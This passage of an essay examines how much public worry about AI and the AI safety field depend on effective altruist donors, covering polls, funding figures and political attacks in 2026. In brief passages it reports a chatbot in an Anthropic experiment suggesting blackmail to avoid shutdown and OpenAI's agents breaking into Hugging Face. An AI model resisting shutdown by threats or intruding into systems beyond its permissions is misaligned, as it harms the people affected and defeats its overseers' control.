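The movement could still have influenced the public indirectly, through the open letters of 2023 and the warnings of 2026. But when Monmouth repeated its question in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and two months before the first letter, 55% were already worried, so the letters can't have caused that increase. YouGov's figures for extinction then fell during 2023 and 2024, when effective altruists were spending heavily on AI safety and governments were opening institutes to work on it. The figures should have risen if the movement's efforts were driving public opinion.

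The warnings of September 2026 reached far more people than effective altruism ever had. In the Reuters poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, who had early ties to effective altruism, made the best-known of those calls, so some of the movement's arguments were surely reaching the public through him. But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that such news only modestly changes how people rate the danger.

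People mostly believed AI executives' warnings, even though they didn't trust the executives. Nearly three-quarters of respondents told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only 26% of those polled by *Politico* called the executives' warnings about extinction a marketing stunt. People may have reasoned that a company has little to gain by calling its own product dangerous, or they may have already believed what the executives were saying.

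Some people may have become worried by using AI, as Hinton did by watching what the new models could do. In YouGov's poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But young people use AI more and were also more worried about several other possible causes of extinction, including an asteroid impact, so age may account for much of the difference. Heavy users were also less negative than non-users about AI's general impact in early 2026, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) recorded negative views among 34% of heavy users and 46% of non-users.

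People close to effective altruism had a clearer influence on what pollsters ask. YouGov first asked its question about the end of the human race in April 2023, in a poll of 20,810 adults, straight after a question that quoted the Future of Life Institute's letter. YouGov ran the second poll without the letter question and got almost the same answers. But the letter had helped to make extinction a subject that pollsters asked about. Newspapers could then report that nearly half the country was concerned, though many people would also have said they were concerned about benefits fraud committed with AI if pollsters had asked about that.

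### The widening gap between the parties

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. A similar gap has opened over the speed of AI development. At the end of May 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press's October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said it was developing too fast.

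Trump's attitude can explain this more easily than effective altruists' arguments, which apply equally to people of both parties. He has called warnings about AI a hoax, and Axios (2026) suggests that his enthusiasm may be reassuring some of his own party. In a Harris poll that Axios published in May, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Liberals have also had their own reasons to worry more, including the fear of losing their jobs, which was more common among Democrats in the same poll, and AI executives' closeness to Trump.

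The size of the partisan gap depends on the question. In *Politico*'s poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity. In the October poll by ABC, the *Post* and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Most Trump voters in *Politico*'s poll thought the danger was possible, even though his supporters have heard him dismiss it more often than other people have.

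## How much of the field still depends on effective altruist money and people?

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who used to be Trump's chief adviser on AI, thinks Americans distrust the technology because effective altruist billionaires paid to frighten them. Independent research institutes, training programmes and campaigns about extinction do still rely heavily on effective altruist donors. But companies and governments now employ many of the people who work on AI safety, and could keep paying them even if all those donors stopped giving.

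### The donors and everyone else

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been the field's largest donor for about a decade. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese, who compiles figures on the field, estimated in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had spent about $336 million on AI safety since it began, roughly 12% of all its grants. In February 2025 it invited proposals for another $40 million of technical research. Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Future of Life Institute has its own money because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a fortune in another cryptocurrency in 2021.

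| Source | Rough amount | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $46 million for AI safety in 2023 | Later growth, and grants that recruit effective altruists in general |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million in 2025, mostly for AI | Tallinn's investments in AI companies |
| Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute | $665 million when he gave it | The fall in the currency's value before the institute could sell it all |
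| British government | £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute | Other public research money |
| Frontier developers | Not published | Everything |

A rough calculation suggests that the last row is probably the largest. In November 2026, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work. If each of them costs the company $500,000 a year, which would be modest for an AI researcher in San Francisco, 100 people cost $50 million a year. That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants for all of 2023, and it covers only the staff newly moved to this work at one company. Some of them will be fixing ordinary security holes, so the comparison slightly overstates Anthropic's safety spending.

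Effective altruists helped fund the companies' early years. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy reportedly donated $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The money mattered to OpenAI as a young non-profit but would make no difference to it now.

Other donors now fund AI safety too. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a charity linked to the TED conferences, announced $17 million for METR. Schmidt Sciences, which the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt co-founded, started a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute opened a £15 million fund for alignment research with help from Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian government, Amazon and Anthropic. AI ethics has its own donors. In October 2025 a group of foundations including Ford and MacArthur promised $500 million over five years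 for work on AI's effects on democracy, jobs and education. That averages $100 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2023.

Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI, according to Khaleej Times. McAleese's 12% figure supports his claim. But AI safety could still depend on that money, because a small share of a very large fortune can be most of a small research institute's budget.

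The donors' importance may soon grow again. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's stock market listing has made that wealth much easier to spend. If a good part of it goes to AI safety, the field will depend on people who got rich from a company it is supposed to watch. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts AI progress, says in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that many people in AI safety already risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would really hurt them.

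### What happened when FTX collapsed

Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, in its first year. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. Then his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, could not return its customers' money. On 10 November the fund's staff resigned together and warned that it would probably fail to honour many of its grants.

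The collapse of FTX is the closest thing to a test of whether the field can withstand losing a big effective altruist donor, and the field did well. By McAleese's estimates, its full-time workforce grew from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Silva and Oduro counted eight times as many safety papers at leading conferences in 2025 as in 2023. The Center for AI Safety, which had received $6.5 million from FTX, published the statement on extinction six months after the collapse.

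But the test was lenient. Open Philanthropy invited people who had lost FTX grants to apply to it, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 20 days after the FTX fund's staff resigned. So the field lost one donor while a richer one, Moskovitz, was still giving, and just as the rest of the world became interested in AI. Nobody has seen what would happen if he stopped.

Bankman-Fried's biggest contribution was the $500 million that FTX invested in Anthropic in 2022. Two years later, the bankrupt exchange's administrators sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, many of them to an Abu Dhabi state fund. Anthropic kept the original investment and continued operating. The source of an organisation's early funding matters much less once it has something to sell.

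### Counting the people

McAleese estimated that 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, which is the best-known estimate of the field's size. About 600 did technical research, and about 500 worked on policy, training and other non-technical jobs. To get this figure, he listed organisations and estimated how many of these people worked at each.

This method works for a small institute whose whole staff does the same thing. It works badly for companies, which don't say how many of their employees work on safety, and for universities, where a computer science professor may write about interpretability one year and something else the next. Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers found 1,233 authors who had written at least two papers and used only safety keywords, about twice McAleese's number of technical researchers. Many of them probably don't consider themselves part of an AI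 safety community. A list of organisations that describe their work as AI safety will mostly cover the part of the field that effective altruists built, so it makes the whole field look more dependent on them than it is.

In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and, separately, about 250 effective altruists who did other work. Around 80% of the researchers were receiving some kind of funding. This is very weak evidence about the field as a whole, because AE Studio found nearly everyone through LessWrong and the EA Forum. The survey probably missed salaried safety engineers at companies such as Google who had no account on either forum. AE Studio also offered a $40 donation to charity for each researcher who was on a grant at the time, and 93 of them qualified.

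The effective altruists' answers are more useful. On average, they rated global health, animal welfare and research into which causes to support as more promising than AI risk. Most considered AI risk "somewhat promising" but expected other effective altruists to call it "very promising". About a quarter agreed that long-term causes should be the movement's main focus, while respondents had expected over 40% to agree.

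AE Studio pointed out that the large funders' spending was closer to what members thought everyone believed than to what members actually believed. The survey gives some support to the movement's critics, because it suggests that a few donors and their advisers, more than the members, made AI such a large cause. Members may have moved closer to the donors since then. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Peter Singer (2026) cites another survey from 2024, of about 1,850 people, in which 61% would put the movement's resources into present suffering and 35% into long-term causes. He adds that concern about AI has grown a great deal inside and outside the movement.

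The movement can also have influence through people in programmes it doesn't fund. Britain's research agency ARIA put £59 million of public money into a programme called Safeguarded AI, and chose as the programme's first director a researcher who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The programme would survive the loss of every effective altruist donor, but it came from much the same circle of people.

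### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

When Sacks made his accusation in November 2025, he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media researcher who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. The journalist Eva Roytburg reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025) that Weiss-Blatt traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt concluded that the result was "a top down" movement with no grassroots.

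The total is believable. Buterin's gift alone would account for two-thirds of a billion dollars if she counted it at its original value. But a lot of the other donors' money went to technical research, such as grants for doctoral students to study the inside of language models. Whether or not that research is a good use of the money, it doesn't frighten the public.

Sacks argued that the money changed public opinion, citing an Ipsos poll in which people in China were about twice as likely as Americans to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. That comparison can't support his conclusion, because China and the United States differ in too many other ways. The Dutch were also slightly less positive than Americans, which is hard to explain by donor spending, since most of it was in the United States.

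Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, raised a simpler objection when he told Eva Roytburg that most people worry about things like cheating, bias and losing their jobs. The polls support his claim, and it would be strange if a successful campaign about extinction had left people worried mainly about jobs.

The Trump administration began making this charge in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay on slowing down. Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026) reports in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the philosophy "defective altruism". Yáñez-Richards reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the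 defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Sankar wrote that in both, a small enlightened group claims special knowledge of the future and restricts everyone else for their own good.

That month a memo began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who didn't work for the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the network.

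Some of this is accurate. The network built a route into AI safety jobs, and many effective altruists care about shrimp. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* mentions that Karnofsky was Dario Amodei's roommate before becoming his brother-in-law. But Amodei was an early follower of the movement, and other people founded its organisations. The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried without connecting them directly to Amodei. Curi and Caputo found that dislike of the movement wasn't confined to Trump's side. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company called the movement's beliefs "crazy" and dangerous.

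Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that many effective altruists support export controls that keep advanced chips from China, and that Horizon, the fellowship organisation, mentioned such controls in two of its profiles of fellows. One fellow worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The movement's support for the controls is awkward for its critics in the Trump administration, whose main complaint is that slowing down would let China win. The administration itself loosened the controls. When Republicans in Congress proposed new limits, the chipmaker Nvidia, which stood to make as much as $50 billion in a year from China, blamed the idea on left-wing "doomers".

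### Was "Pacing the Frontier" an effective altruist plot?

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the most detailed case. It described a "premeditated" effort by effective altruists to use the Hugging Face break-in, the staff letter and Coxon's resignation to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. Its evidence is a long list of grants, former jobs, forum accounts, marriages and past relationships.

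The strongest links to effective altruism are through METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in. Beth Barnes of METR founded an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015, and Coefficient Giving is among Redwood's largest donors. Neither group would satisfy someone who wants an investigator with no connection to effective altruism. But OpenAI chose to give both groups access, and it published its own account of the attack on the same day.

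The staff letter's links to effective altruism are weaker. From 2024 to 2025, Page Hedley, one of the leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. The Stanford Review points out that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, so the money arrived before Hedley did.

The newspaper connects Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to the movement through the Roots of Progress Institute and its "fellow effective altruist" founder, Jason Crawford. But Crawford is known for promoting faster technological progress, and has written on the EA Forum about where he and effective altruists disagree. The article also leaves out the most relevant fact about Adler. He worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years, so he knew what worried the staff of AI companies without having to hear it from a donor.

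Encode AI, the other group behind the letter, does have a real link, since it receives money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. But the article is wrong to say that Tallinn leads the institute as well as the fund. He co-founded the institute with four other people, and the physicist Max Tegmark has been its public face for years.

*The Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Kokotajlo and a lawyer at Encode AI. He must have planned the announcement with a journalist, and he probably told some sympathetic people about it beforehand. People who leave a company to accuse it of something terrible usually prepare this way, and the timing doesn't show where he got his opinion.

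Effective altruists have funded most of the AI safety groups that have existed for any length of time, so anyone who traces the funding of these groups will find effective altruists, whether or not the groups planned anything together. DataRepublican, a right-wing Substack writer who has mapped the network, describes how the suspicion of coordination began. Commentators noticed that politicians and executives were repeating Coxon's warning almost at once, traced the money behind groups such as METR, and kept finding the effective altruist label.

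### Paying for videos

The videos that AI safety groups pay for give the movement's opponents better evidence of a campaign aimed at the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a gathering in Berkeley at the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who already make popular videos. During those weeks, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean automation at work as well as catastrophe. About a dozen people took part, including one who had previously made videos about novels.

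ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence, pays for videos on established channels. Its own videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

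The campaign is real, and viewers have good reason to want to know who paid for it, but it is small and recent. Its $100,000 a month comes to $1.2 million a year, while Leading the Future, the AI industry's political network, spent at least $54 million on the midterms. More than half of Americans were already worried about intelligent machines in January 2023, before most of these programmes existed.

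The funding hasn't done much to make creators repeat their funders' views either. Hank Green, who presents *SciShow*, said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow, mostly makes videos about work and jobs. The need to attract viewers may distort the message more than the funding does. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views.

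Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability, thinks the money flowing into both camps has polarised the subject, so policymakers treat AI safety as something either to embrace or to resist. She also thinks AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

### The critique from the left

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack effective altruism as one of seven overlapping beliefs. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. (Extropianism and cosmism are older hopes of using technology to overcome death and spread through space.) Gebru and Torres argue that the seven share many leading figures and donors, inherited ideas from the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century, and have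 driven the race to build AGI. In their view, both those who promise a utopia and those who warn of extinction belong to this tradition and distract from the harm AI companies are doing now to workers and minorities.

Gebru and Torres's second argument, about engineering, is better than the one about ancestry. Engineers test a bridge or a medicine against a definite use. A machine that is supposed to do anything has no definite use, so nobody can write down the conditions it must satisfy or show that it is safe. Gebru and Torres conclude that companies should build systems for specific tasks and stop trying to build AGI. Several people at PauseAI would agree with the whole argument.

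The history is partly right. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But he has little in common with a student who joined effective altruism out of concern about malaria, and grouping them under one acronym doesn't explain much about either. Few of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' surveys can have belonged to any of the seven groups.

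Sacks says the donors' money held AI back, while Gebru and Torres say it helped to build AI. Open Philanthropy's $30 million for OpenAI and the early investments in Anthropic fit Gebru and Torres's account better, though other investors would probably have paid for large language models eventually.

In *Effective obfuscation*, a post on Citation Needed, the technology critic Molly White makes a related objection, that effective altruists turn "enormously complex goals" into equations that are supposed to be impartial. Together these critics raise the question of why a few very rich people should decide which dangers get studied, which tends to get lost in the argument over extinction. The question would be fair even if the donors had chosen correctly, because if AI might kill everyone, it would still be odd for the world's response to depend on what Moskovitz thought important.

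### What the movement and its defenders replied

Singer first took the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" for satire. His reply lists what the movement has done for the poor. GiveWell says donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends, and estimates that this will save over 340,000 lives. Singer also says he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised some effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. The memo's author had called him the movement's philosophical touchstone, but he disagrees with the part of the movement the memo was written to attack.

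Singer also suggests that the administration may have singled out Anthropic because, in February 2026, the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human control. He can't prove this, but a quarrel over military contracts would explain why Amodei became the main target when Altman and Musk had also called for a slowdown.

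Robinson replied more mildly, telling AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them and that he wanted to use the attention to explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety, though he agreed that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis. Sjir Hoeijmakers, the head of Giving What We Can, saw an advantage in having no leader, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader also makes the movement harder to accuse of giving orders and harder to hold responsible.

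*The Economist*, in the editorial carried by the Hindustan Times, called the movement "admirable, but dangerous". It said critics were attacking the people because that was easier than attacking the argument. It credited effective altruists with repeatedly predicting how fast AI would improve, and noted that several of the year's accidents resembled scenarios from their old blog posts. But it worried that when extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh the interests of everyone alive today, and that people who believe they are acting for trillions may come to think only they can be trusted with the technology.

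DataRepublican makes much the same point more aggressively, claiming that effective altruists only need to show that the chance of extinction isn't zero. This is a good objection to some longtermist arguments, but a weaker one against the case for AI safety that most people now make, because the typical answer in AI Impacts' latest survey was a 10% chance of disaster. That risk would be worrying even if we counted only the eight billion people alive today, although one may well doubt the 10% figure.

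### From a grant to a hoax

Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. A critic who uses a list of grants to support that claim also has to show that the recipients share the donors' beliefs, that they acted together, that the concern would disappear without the donors, and that it is unfounded.

Recipients often share their donors' beliefs, but usually because the donors sought out people who agreed with them. Barnes was running an effective altruism society seven years before METR's work began, so the money can't be why she shares her donors' beliefs. Other recipients, such as the computer science professors who used FTX grants to avoid teaching, don't agree with their donors at all.

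Some of them also acted together. The staff letter's website named both of the non-profits that helped organise it, but other groups may have been less open. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, an article about the origins of Humans First, quotes a claim that effective altruism's allies "hire enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship". More than 60 Trump loyalists signed a Humans First letter asking him to approve powerful models before release. Even if the claim is true and effective altruist money paid for that letter, Bannon still signed it, and he has no reason to take instructions from effective altruists.

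A single plan behind all this is harder to find, because effective altruists disagree about Anthropic, pausing and how much AI matters. The companies don't act as if they were part of such a plan either. Mowshowitz points out in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that they discourage current employees from talking publicly about extinction, mainly through workplace culture.

Without effective altruist donors, Redwood Research, the student fellowships and the sponsored videos would shrink badly or close. The companies' safety teams, Britain's institute and the laws in Illinois and the EU would continue. Public worry would probably change little, since it was already common in 2015, the year before Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area.

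Mowshowitz reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, became worried about extinction by reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. So the network did persuade him, but through a book that anyone can buy. Soares says he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington to meet one member of Congress after the break-in and Coxon's resignation, about six turned up with questions. The news had changed, but he was making the same argument he had made for years.

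The last step of the argument fails even if all the others succeed, because AI could be dangerous even if effective altruists had paid for every warning ever published about it. The same reasoning would let one refute Sacks by pointing to his investments in technology companies, or Nvidia by pointing to its sales in China, but neither fact is evidence of how a more capable model will behave.

Funding does affect how much weight to give to numbers, however. A hundred researchers whom one donor chose for their beliefs are weaker evidence than a hundred who reached the same view separately. The critics are right to ask where people got their opinions, and they have shown that the organisations quoted most often in the news are less independent of one another than a reader might assume. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer with no obvious ties to the movement, resigned from Google because he thought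 AI was progressing too fast and didn't want to help build chips to speed it up. His judgement counts for more than another statement from a group that Tallinn funds, though he could also be wrong. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. OpenAI and Hugging Face both said that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so readers don't need to know who funds METR to establish that it happened.
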